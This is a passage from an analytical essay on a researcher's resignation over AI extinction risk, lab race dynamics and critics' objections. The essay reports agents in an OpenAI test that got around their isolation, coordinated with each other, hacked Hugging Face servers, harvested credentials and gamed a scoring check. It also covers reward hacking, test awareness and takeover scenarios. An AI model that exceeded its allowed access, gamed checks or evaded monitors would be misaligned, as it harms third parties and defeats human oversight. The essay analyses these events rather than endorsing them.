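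Hamiel objects that there is no evidence today for a rapid takeoff through recursive self-improvement. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the idea a "warmed-over" trope that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.

They are right that nobody has shown the whole loop working. No lab has reported a model that designed, trained and tested its successor without people. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, which means he did not think it had happened by May 2026. But the first step now has considerable evidence, and the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is the sort of technical detail that Newport says is missing. There is much weaker evidence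 that each round makes the next one faster.

Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) that an AI system with goals of its own would have the same reason to fear a more capable successor as people do, because the successor might not share its goals. This is a good objection to stories in which an AI secretly rewrites itself. It applies less to what labs are doing, because their researchers run the process and can continue whether or not a model wants a successor. A model that sabotaged the work to protect itself would slow self-improvement, but it would also be dangerously misaligned.

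### Whether language models can surpass people

Newport does not think Anthropic or OpenAI can create superintelligence. He writes that nobody knows how to build it, that it may not be possible, and that scaling up language models "won't be nearly enough". In his earlier essay, he wrote that agents built on language models can't become superintelligent on their own, because the models' abilities are more limited and uneven than OpenAI's press releases suggest.

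He published both essays within two days of the thread, and the evidence has changed since. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where strong school students solve each problem in an hour or two. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem 14 months later, on the day Coxon resigned. In October 2026 it released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

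On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The hypothesis is about how the prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. In 16 months, AI had gone from solving school competition problems to helping solve the best-known open problem in mathematics.

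Newport also pointed out that many of the most impressive AI systems, such as those behind a Nobel prize for work on proteins, have little to do with language models. This is less true now. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) showed general-purpose models designing new proteins with some help from specialised ones. UA.News (November 2026) reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* that about 11% of the designs bound to their targets in the laboratory.

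None of this is superintelligence, and mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check every step of a proof. An agent can try thousands of approaches and find out immediately which ones fail. Nobody can check a plan for running a company or taking over a country in the same way. The TASTE results illustrate the unevenness Newport describes, since models that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis do little better than chance at picking promising research.

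AI research falls between the two. A lab can score a change to pretraining with a single number, the average penalty for wrong predictions, so agents get clear feedback. But each trial uses a lot of computing power, and an improvement in a small model may disappear in a large one. The mathematics results make it much harder to believe that language models are close to their limits, though they don't show that models will overtake people at everything.

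Marcus is less sceptical than Newport about the long run. He says machines are not superintelligent yet but presumably will be eventually. He objects mainly to the later steps.

### What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face

The best evidence on hacking comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking problems. In each problem, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, to prove it got in. OpenAI was running the models in isolated test environments to find out what they could do and what safeguards they would need. They had fewer safeguards than its public products.

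OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test included 198 problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these rarely gave up. They got around the controls meant to isolate them, left messages for one another, and began looking for answers on other companies' computers. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. The agents targeted Hugging Face because it held data related to the test.

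About 700 agents took part in the attacks, according to METR's investigation, cited in Albergotti's *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face traced roughly 17,600 automated actions. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring. OpenAI said its products and customer data were unaffected.

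An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people handling it did not understand the cause. The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI got a security alert on 19 July, made the connection the next day and announced it on 21 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) listed the delay among its main takeaways.

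Most of the agents already had the correct flag because they had cheated in easier ways. They had read online that the scoring program also checked how an agent found the flag, and many kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the program didn't include the check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

Sam Altman called the hack "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). In August OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and said it showed that existing models could cause loss-of-control incidents. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August it was still delaying its largest planned run. Axios reports that Meta, like Anthropic, said in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

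Newport thinks the danger comes from one kind of AI agent, which has hacking tools, runs on a model stripped of its usual refusals, faces few checks on its actions, and works for days without supervision. He compares this to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. He points out that ordinary coding agents have a good record. OpenAI had scanned tens of millions of records of their work and found no high-severity incidents.

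Much of OpenAI's own account supports him. When the company later ran the same kind of test with the normal ChatGPT setup, its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but had not switched them on for the original test. The current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

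But OpenAI had not given these agents access to the open internet or a way to talk to one another. The agents found both on their own, and agents had started doing this in May, during training. Newport's solution is to stop developing such agents, and he expects the companies would lose almost nothing by stopping. A lab could probably do without the hacking tools outside security work. Giving up long unsupervised runs would be much harder, since OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem that way.

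The attack shows that AI agents can break into a real technology company, divide up the work and go unnoticed for about a week. This makes Coxon's prediction about hacking more plausible, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test, they physically harmed nobody, and OpenAI could shut down the runs once it knew about them. The agents also repeatedly interfered with one another's work.

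### Why an AI system's goals might differ from ours

Soares gave a short version of the usual argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said AI systems are "grown rather than crafted". Training produces whatever internal mechanisms get good scores, and these can include drives that nobody asked for. Such drives are a nuisance in a weak system, but a system much smarter than people would be able to act on them.

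The attack on Hugging Face is a small example. OpenAI found that while it was training a predecessor of the research model, that model increasingly tried to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems. These attempts sometimes worked, so training reinforced them. OpenAI had partly trained a model to find high scores wherever it could, though nobody had designed it to break into other companies.

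Marcus objects that machines aren't trying to take over the world, and he doesn't expect them to any time soon. That fairly describes the agents in July. However, the argument doesn't require a machine that wants power for its own sake, because power is useful for almost any goal. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their assigned problems and started collecting passwords and access that might help the group. To take over, a system would have to keep doing something like this for months and hide it from people, and none has.

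The models had learned something about limits, but another agent could easily persuade them to ignore those limits. Some of the agents that found the message board refused to join in, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another noted that Hugging Face was outside its task and paused, but it carried on after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

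Oversight is supposed to catch such problems before they matter, but Coxon worries about models that know when someone is testing them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company thinks. It also warns that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. The company had raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is.

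METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

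The review was fairly lightweight. The reviewers relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The review is still probably the most relevant evidence for Coxon's fourth step. If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited ability, it should rise as they improve, unless alignment and monitoring improve too. Recursive self-improvement would make the models improve faster.

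Racing could also weaken oversight even if no model deceives anyone. Coxon told Axios that a company under pressure might "skip steps in the oversight process". In July, OpenAI had monitors that could have caught the agents but wasn't using them.

### From breaking into computers to holding power

Hacking a company is still far from controlling a country. To gain lasting power, an AI system would probably first have to copy its weights, the large files that hold what it has learned, to machines that its developer does not control and that have enough chips to run it. It would then need money, which it could earn or steal, and people or robots to do physical work. Alternatively, companies and governments might hand the system more and more decisions because it makes them well, until they could no longer manage without it.

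Shutting down a dangerous AI system could be harder than many people first assume. It worked in July, when OpenAI began stopping the runs soon after its alert. But OpenAI owned the machines, and it still took about a week to notice the problem. If copies of a system were running on thousands of rented or stolen servers in different countries, nobody could turn them all off at once. People might also hesitate to switch off a system that ran their hospitals and banks.

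Another response is that humanity would have powerful AI on its side too. Albergotti argues that the attack on Hugging Face tested this idea and that it "came up short". It wasn't a very good test because OpenAI had left its best monitors off. The attack showed that a company may fail to use its defences, and OpenAI's later results suggest that the monitors would have worked fairly well against these particular agents. A superintelligent system would be better at avoiding monitors, but later monitors might be better too. The outcome probably depends on how quickly each side improves, which nobody can predict with much confidence.

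Hamiel points out that although AI can manipulate people, people can also easily manipulate AI. The agent that obeyed an anonymous "GO" is an example. If the same weakness remained in much more capable systems, both defenders and criminals could exploit it.

### The missing account of how everyone would die

Hamiel advises readers to ask anyone who predicts extinction how it would happen. He complains that the usual answer is that a very powerful AI will "figure it out", which he calls magic. Marcus also writes that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how that leads to every human dying. He considers this step the weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and says he has never seen anyone who shares their view address it with sophistication.

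One of the two endings of the forecast *AI 2027* tells such a story in detail. The leading AI systems persuade governments to let them build a huge robot economy. By 2030 the systems no longer need people, who are in the way of what the systems plan to build. They release engineered diseases that kill almost everyone, and drones hunt down the survivors.

This story gives a means and a reason, so someone has answered Hamiel's question. But it could still be very unlikely, despite its detail. It requires robots to replace the world's workforce within a few years, and factories take time to build however clever the designer is. An AI system that killed everyone before robots could replace them would lose the people who run its power stations and make its chips.

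Killing everyone is also extremely hard. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, many of them in remote places. RAND, an American research institute, examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its researchers concluded that to cause extinction, an AI system would have to aim for it, control the relevant physical systems, keep running without human maintenance, and persuade or deceive people. They could not show that AI would definitely pose an extinction threat in any of these scenarios, but they also "could not rule out the possibility".

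Hamiel attributes that last statement to researchers' habit of never ruling anything out completely, and says that people worried about AI seize on minuscule probabilities. RAND's finding is good evidence that extinction would be difficult to cause, but it doesn't show that the probability is minuscule. That estimate is Hamiel's own. The four requirements would also be much easier for a superintelligent system to meet than for any existing system.

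Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can expect to lose to a superintelligence without knowing how, just as someone who plays chess against the best computer program can be certain of losing without being able to predict its moves. Anyone who could predict the moves would play just as well as the program.

The reply partly answers Hamiel, since people could prepare for a plan they could foresee in detail. But people know from millions of games that chess programs win, and the rules of chess define exactly what losing means. Nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humanity, and humanity could lose control of the world without dying out. The comparison therefore supports a fear of takeover much better than a fear of extinction.

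In October, Marcus warned of deaths from AI (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). A cyberattack on a hospital or a water supply could kill people without superintelligence, and the events of summer 2026 make it easy to see how.

Takeover would still make extinction more likely, because people's survival would then depend on the system's goals. But a system securely in charge would have no obvious reason to kill people quickly. It could keep them alive for as long as it needed their labour, or indefinitely if doing so took few resources.

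## Why companies that fear AI keep building it

According to Coxon, people at Anthropic justify building powerful AI by saying that it is coming whatever any one company does. They argue that if careful people don't build it, less careful people will, so a careful company should be at the front.

Coxon didn't attribute this argument to OpenAI, where he thought many people had not grasped the stakes. Someone who sees AI as an ordinary product doesn't need a special justification for selling it. But OpenAI was founded on a similar argument, which Sam Altman made about Google in his 2015 email to Elon Musk. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI and started a competing company.

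### Anthropic's own version

Dario Amodei set out the company's reasoning in three essays in 2026. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". Four days after the thread, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He wanted a middle way in which companies compete on safety.

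He calls this the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei denied that it means building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He wrote that the aim is to show that responsible practices are possible and let competition spread them. For example, he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

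Coxon's version requires Anthropic to be first, but a company can set an example from second place. Amodei says his strategy works to some extent when Anthropic is behind and better when it is ahead. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Amodei is also building AI because he thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, a reason Coxon left out. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right, each year of delay means many people die who could have been saved. That is a good reason for someone to build AI, but it doesn't settle who should build it or how much risk is worth taking to get it sooner.

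In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) infers a more aggressive plan from the company's behaviour. On this reading, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause and use its lead for alignment research, before building a system powerful enough to make the world safe through one decisive action. Anthropic has not described its plan this way, but CA23's version is much closer to what Coxon said he heard.

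### Whether one company's stopping would change anything

Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone if Anthropic builds it and a 20% chance if a rival does, and that each is equally likely to finish first. With Anthropic in the race, the risk is 15%. If Anthropic stops and the rival carries on, the risk rises to 20%. Stopping therefore reduces the risk only if it has more than a 25% chance of ending the race altogether, because 75% of 20% is 15%.

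If Anthropic stopped, it might have a real chance of doing that. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company is currently winning. When the leader stops, its rivals have one less reason to hurry. Governments would also find it hard to ignore a company that gave up a valuation near $2 trillion because it was afraid of killing everyone. But its customers and many of its researchers would probably go straight to its competitors. No frontier lab has tried stopping, so nobody knows whether it would work.

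Newport recalls in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop* that when the American biotech industry worried about genetic engineering in the 1990s, it asked Congress and international bodies to restrict the worst uses instead of rushing to clone humans before China could. This shows that an industry can ask for limits on itself. But cloning people was never going to bring in most of the biotech industry's revenue, whereas an AI company that asks for limits on more capable models is asking to limit its main product.

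### Whether being first makes anyone safer

A leading company can slow down without being overtaken for as long as its lead lasts. Amodei believes an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that existing models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight.

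CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. If that is roughly right, being first would give Anthropic less than a tenth of even the shorter period Amodei mentions. The rest would require other companies to slow down too, and then it would matter much less who is first.

Finishing first also protects people only if it stops later developers from causing a disaster. If a careful company builds a safe superintelligence in March and a careless one builds an unsafe one in June, the careful company has to be able to prevent the unsafe one from causing a disaster. This is presumably why CA23 says the plan ends in a decisive action. Any such action would give one private company enormous power over everyone else, which is what Coxon objected to in his remark about Slack.

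A careful company also needs to know how to build a superintelligence safely, and Evan Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning one. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still "insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks Anthropic's approach is good enough if alignment mostly requires competence and care, but that the outlook is grim if it is harder.

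### How reckless the rivals are

Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. The evidence on OpenAI is mixed. Its agents attacked Hugging Face while its best monitors were switched off, a serious failure. But paddo notes that its chief scientist had called for "extreme caution", and according to Karpf, Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal.

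Anthropic's record has flaws too. The Next Web notes that in February the company weakened its promise to pause, and in April a version of its Mythos model escaped a controlled test environment. Amodei says it would be a mistake to treat the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute also gave the two companies similar grades, which suggests a fairly small gap between them.

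CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, still considers its models obviously better aligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways. So Anthropic may well be the more careful of the two. But the race argument works only if the difference is large. In the example above, if the rival's risk were 12% instead of 20%, Anthropic's presence would lower the total risk only from 12% to 11%, and stopping would be justified if it had about a one in twelve chance of ending the race.

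Fear of China gives Anthropic little reason to race against OpenAI, because American companies could all slow down together and still stay ahead of Chinese developers, as long as the delay was shorter than their lead. Amodei accepts that they could do this. He wants export controls on chips to protect the lead, and he wants to use some of it to work on safety. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

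### Whether joining the race speeds it up

It almost certainly does to some extent, since Amodei says so. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can race to the top on safety, and that this induces other companies to run both races. He considers that a bad deal because he thinks even the best current safety practices are woefully inadequate.

The safety benefits of the deal may be real. According to CA23, Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices, and commercial success has given it far more influence over policy than it would otherwise have. Mowshowitz also likes the story about recruits, but he worries that some candidates praise a safety practice mainly to get hired by Anthropic.

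Even a modest speed-up could cancel out the benefit. Suppose competition with Anthropic makes everyone hastier, so that the risk is 12% if Anthropic builds superintelligence and 26% if its rival does. The average is 19%, barely below the 20% risk without Anthropic. Stopping would then be justified if it had even a 5% chance of ending the race. If the rival's risk rose to 30%, Anthropic's presence would raise the overall risk. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so people who agree about the facts can disagree about whether Anthropic should exist.

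### Two companies that can race or pause

The rival's behaviour has been fixed in the argument so far, but the rival is also deciding what to do. In this example, two companies each choose to race or pause. The table gives one company's scores in two kinds of race. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

| What happens | Winnable race | Dangerous race |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival pauses | 4 | 2 |
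| Both pause | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It pauses and the rival races | 1 | 0 |

In the winnable race, the company that races alone gets a huge prize and keeps control of what it builds. If the rival pauses, racing scores 4 and pausing scores 3. If the rival races, racing scores 2 and pausing scores 1. Racing is better either way, so both companies race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Chinese commentators saw in Coxon's story.

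In the dangerous race, each company does best by copying the other. A company that races alone may build something it can't control, so if the rival pauses, pausing scores 3 and racing scores 2. If the rival races, racing scores 1 and pausing scores 0.

The choice then depends on trust. Let *p* be the company's probability that its rival will pause. Pausing has an expected score of 3*p*, and racing has 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so pausing is better whenever *p* is above one half. Two companies that want the same outcome will therefore both pause if each thinks the other probably will, but both race if each thinks the other probably won't.

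Trust gets harder to sustain as the number of companies grows. If a company has four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of pausing, the chance that all four pause is 41%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 66%.

The score of 0 for being left behind is also an assumption. It makes sense if the rival would control its AI and use it badly, or if a second careful company would improve the odds. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that everyone dies no matter who builds superintelligence, being left behind is no worse than racing and losing everything. The 0 then becomes a 1 and a company never loses by pausing, so the fear of being beaten is strongest for someone who thinks the winner will survive.

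Much of the dispute about Anthropic is over whether this is the dangerous kind of race. Hubinger's statement that there is no plan suggests that it is, as does Amodei's forecast that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. But Amodei also writes that with the right choices the risks can be "very small", and a company that expects to make those choices will think it can win the race.

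Suppose one company thinks the AI race is winnable and another thinks it is dangerous. The confident company will race whatever happens, and the frightened one races too because it knows this. One overconfident developer is therefore enough to start a race that everyone else would rather avoid, which is a good reason for Coxon's demand that anyone entering it have "extraordinary confidence".

### Whether companies could check a pause

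Inspection could be enough in the dangerous race, because a company that sees its rival pausing wants to pause as well and needs only reliable information. In the winnable race, knowing that a rival has paused makes racing more tempting, so a pause needs a penalty. Racing there is always one point better than pausing, so a two-point fine works if the chance of catching a company that cheats is above 50%.

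Repeated choices can sometimes deter cheating without the fine. If the companies choose again every month, and each threatens to resume racing once it sees the other cheat, a company that cheats in the winnable race scores 4, then 2, then 2, for a total of 8 over three months. It would score 9 by honestly pausing. The threat stops working if cheating takes many months to detect, or if one month's lead decides the race, as it could with recursive self-improvement.

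Amodei proposes to check AI companies by letting outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside each one with access like an employee's. Karpf doubts that this would verify much. Banks also have supervisors on site, but governments require banks to have them and can impose large fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator doing similar work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. Karpf compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

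That objection is most serious if the race is winnable, because companies would then have a reason to deceive their evaluators. If the companies are all mainly frightened, even evaluators with no legal power could help by confirming to each company that the others have slowed down. Amodei also wants governments to require such access, which would partly answer Karpf.

### Newport's "doom trolling" objection

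Newport thinks the companies' reasoning is morally indefensible regardless of the scores. In a New York Times essay published before Coxon resigned, he used "doom trolling" to describe the habit of solemnly describing the harm your product will do while acting as if you can't help making it. His main example was Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In his reading, Anthropic said that slowing down would be good if possible, then concluded that it had to keep going as long as less cautious developers did.

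He sees only two explanations. If the companies really believe their products could wipe out humanity, they should immediately stop any work that brings this closer and spend all their resources on getting others to stop. If they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people to raise their share price, attract engineers or win favourable regulation, and should stop talking that way. He calls both options monstrous. He writes that Ford would never announce that its trucks might burst into flames but that it had to keep selling them because trucks were inevitable.

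Ford can prevent deaths by not making a dangerous truck, but if Anthropic stops building AI, its staff could still die because of a system that someone else built. The comparison with Ford leaves out this difficulty, which is the main one. Newport's two options also leave out the person who sincerely believes both that AI is dangerous and that leaving would increase the danger.

Newport answers that another person's possible wrongdoing "doesn't give you the moral right to do something similar". Many people would agree in ordinary cases, and few would accept "someone else would have robbed the bank more violently" as a defence. But if taking part lowered the chance that everyone dies, refusing would mean accepting more expected deaths to avoid doing wrong oneself. People disagree deeply about whether that is admirable, so Newport is wrong that every reasonable ethical system would demand stopping.

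His case for silence is weaker. If a company keeps building a product it fears, telling people about the danger is better than hiding it, because voters and governments can respond only to risks they know about. He also writes that the harm to the public's mental health has arguably outweighed AI's benefits so far, but offers no evidence.

After the thread, Newport wrote that Anthropic's staff had declared "no interest in stopping". Neither post he quoted says this, and Samuel Marks had written that many staff desperately wanted to slow down.

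Nate Soares makes a more careful version of the objection in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you'd do it more safely, but he has no doubt that anyone who does so takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that made it seem necessary. He thinks Anthropic falls short of that duty. He says that when CNN's Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject, and that his closest approach to an answer was saying the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

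This objection is harder for Anthropic to answer because it holds even if the race argument is right. If a company builds dangerous technology only because others would, it should be unusually eager for rules that bind everyone, including itself. Amodei can point to his proposals for such rules, and he says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz says it has done so only some of the time. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but says he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

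### Whether to stay or resign

Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger and kept his job. In his post, he gave little reason for staying beyond his belief that Anthropic was "trying its best". In The Next Web's interpretation, Hubinger found the race argument good enough to keep working under, and Coxon did not. Marks's comments suggest that pushing for a slowdown from inside is another reason to stay.

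In *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red*, a blogger at Chat GPT Is Eating the World suggests that everyone might have been better off if Coxon had helped Anthropic with safety instead of resigning noisily. The blogger grants that a noisy resignation gets attention but doubts that it achieves much else.

The effect of resigning depends partly on the job. A pretraining researcher who resigns slows the company down, but only by the difference between their work and their replacement's. When a safety researcher resigns, that difference is lost from safety work instead. Coxon had reportedly worked on safety at Anthropic for only a week, so his departure did little to set back its safety work, though he might have contributed something if he had stayed.

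Had Coxon stayed, he would have had to contribute a great deal to match the effect of his thread, which put the risk of extinction in front of a huge audience and drew a response from his chief executive. But Hubinger and Marks could back him up as insiders because they had stayed. If everyone who agreed with Coxon had left, the companies could have dismissed them all as outsiders.

If the most worried people keep resigning from a company, the least worried end up running it. This may partly explain why Coxon found so many people at OpenAI who hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, since Anthropic's founders had left in 2021 and Jan Leike in 2024.

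This reason for staying applies however badly a company behaves, because the company would probably behave worse without its most conscientious employees. So people who stay for this reason need to decide in advance what would make them leave. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and his staff could reasonably ask what evidence would convince him.

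Money makes it harder to think clearly about whether to keep building AI. Axios reports that Anthropic's shares vest only after six months, and in September the company was about to go public. An employee could sincerely find the race argument convincing without noticing how much the shares had influenced their judgment.

Researchers can also do what Coxon asked and "call for different conditions" while they still have their labor to withhold. Labs compete fiercely for staff, and Karpf writes that Anthropic's competitors pay top engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries. If a hundred researchers jointly told their company what would make them leave, they would probably have more influence than if they quit one at a time.

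## Whether Coxon was a sincere and qualified witness

Whether Coxon was sincere, whether he was in a position to know, and whether AI could kill everyone are separate questions. A building could be on fire even if the person shouting "fire" meant it as a prank and knew nothing about it. Critics said that Coxon had spent only a few weeks at Anthropic, that his thread was marketing, and that a public relations firm was behind his interviews. These claims are about his knowledge and sincerity, but critics often treated them as reasons to think that AI won't kill everyone.

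### How long Coxon worked at each company

Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months, so he would have started around early May 2026, but TechSpot reported that he moved there in July. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, in a reply that Osterhout reproduced, was surprised that Coxon could be so definitive "after six weeks on the job". *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) put his time there at about six weeks "or at most a few months", and linked to a post by Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry.

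The six-week figure roughly matches the July date, since six weeks before the thread was 28 July. Bremmer may have got his figure from Zitron, whose post appeared about an hour and a half earlier, judging by the posts' ID numbers on X. So the figure and the date could both come from one claim that several people repeated.

Coxon's own figure is probably right. It fits his other statements to Axios that Anthropic's shares vest after six months and that he left two months before his did. Anthropic has his employment records and could easily have embarrassed him if he had claimed nearly three times his actual time there. But Axios cited no document, so the figure isn't certain. Fortune made the opposite mistake and overstated his time at Anthropic. Its headline referred to his "3 years of working at the lab", which was his combined time at two companies.

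Coxon's and TechSpot's accounts differ only over which company employed him for two or three months. He joined OpenAI in July 2023, about three years and two months before he resigned. By his account, he could have spent up to two years and ten months of that time at OpenAI, and by TechSpot's, three years. Bremmer's reply ignored his years at OpenAI, though Coxon had mentioned both companies in his first post.

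Bremmer has a better point about Anthropic itself. In four months, or even six weeks, a new employee can hear how colleagues justify their work, but it takes longer to learn whether they have always thought that way, or what the company does when safety would cost it a lot of money. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, so a newcomer would have known few of them well.

### What a pretraining researcher sees

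Pretraining researchers often know roughly how good a model will be before anyone trains it. Before a very large training run, they train much smaller models and measure how the average penalty for wrong predictions falls as they add computing power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the penalty is 2.50 with one unit of computing power, 2.30 with ten and 2.14 with a hundred. Each tenfold increase has cut the part above 1.50 by a fifth, from 1.00 to 0.80 to 0.64. If the pattern holds, a run with a thousand units should reach about 2.01.

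Coxon would therefore have had early evidence of whether the labs' methods were yielding smaller improvements, and probably some idea of how much computing power they planned to use next. This makes him a good witness for his claim that progress was not slowing.

However, nobody can tell from a penalty of 2.01 whether a model can break into a bank, or whether it would try. Other teams investigate that, mostly after later stages of training. Coxon may have read their results, but his job gave him no special insight into them. He would also have known little about what executives were saying to governments or rival companies, though his optimism about coordination depends on this. Nobody at any lab has observed a superintelligence, so no job could have given Coxon firsthand knowledge of the danger he feared most.

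Coxon's report that senior people express more fear in private depends on whom he talked to. As a core contributor to GPT-4o, he could plausibly have heard senior colleagues speak candidly. But he didn't say how many people he meant or which company they worked at. If most of these conversations took place at Anthropic, his short time there matters much more for this claim than for his claims about progress.

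### Whether the thread was marketing

According to Osterhout, some people called the thread a marketing ploy. They reason that an AI system capable of killing everyone would have to be extremely powerful, and that powerful systems attract investors. Tenbarge accuses the whole industry, calling apocalyptic announcements a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation. Even if she is right about the industry, Coxon may still have been sincere, since a company can profit from an employee's real fear.

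Anthropic is unlikely to have arranged the thread. The company was weeks away from a planned stock-market listing and had built much of its reputation on safety. *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, an article in the marketing publication ContentGrip, treats the episode as a public relations failure. It argues that a public gap between a company's safety image and what its insiders say can become a business problem when that image is part of the pitch to investors. Anthropic could also describe its technology as powerful and dangerous on its own terms, as it had in *When AI builds itself*, without a departing employee calling the company irresponsible and raising the possibility of a ban on improving its main product.

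Coxon might still have had a financial motive. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because he had left before any of his shares vested. But he still held equity in OpenAI, so he could have profited if frightening people makes AI companies in general more valuable.

The size of his OpenAI holding is not public. If it was worth $2 million, the thread would have had to raise OpenAI's value by 5%, or more than $50 billion at the valuation the company was reportedly seeking, to make him $100,000. Coxon had also accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives and told WIRED that Anthropic was far more responsible, which would be an unlikely way to promote OpenAI's shares. The holding was worth disclosing, but it explains little of what he wrote.

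### What leaving before the shares vested shows

Coxon's departure is evidence that he was sincere, because someone who was faking would have had much less reason to leave. Similarly, a restaurant owner who feeds the fish to their own children gives you better evidence that it is fresh than one who only says so.

Coxon could have worked two more months, received his first Anthropic shares and then published the same thread. Someone who cared mainly about money would probably have waited, especially with a stock-market listing coming. Axios contrasted him with earlier researchers, particularly from Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with vested shares. Its headline said that he "gave up his equity", which slightly exaggerates the sacrifice, since he had not yet earned the shares.

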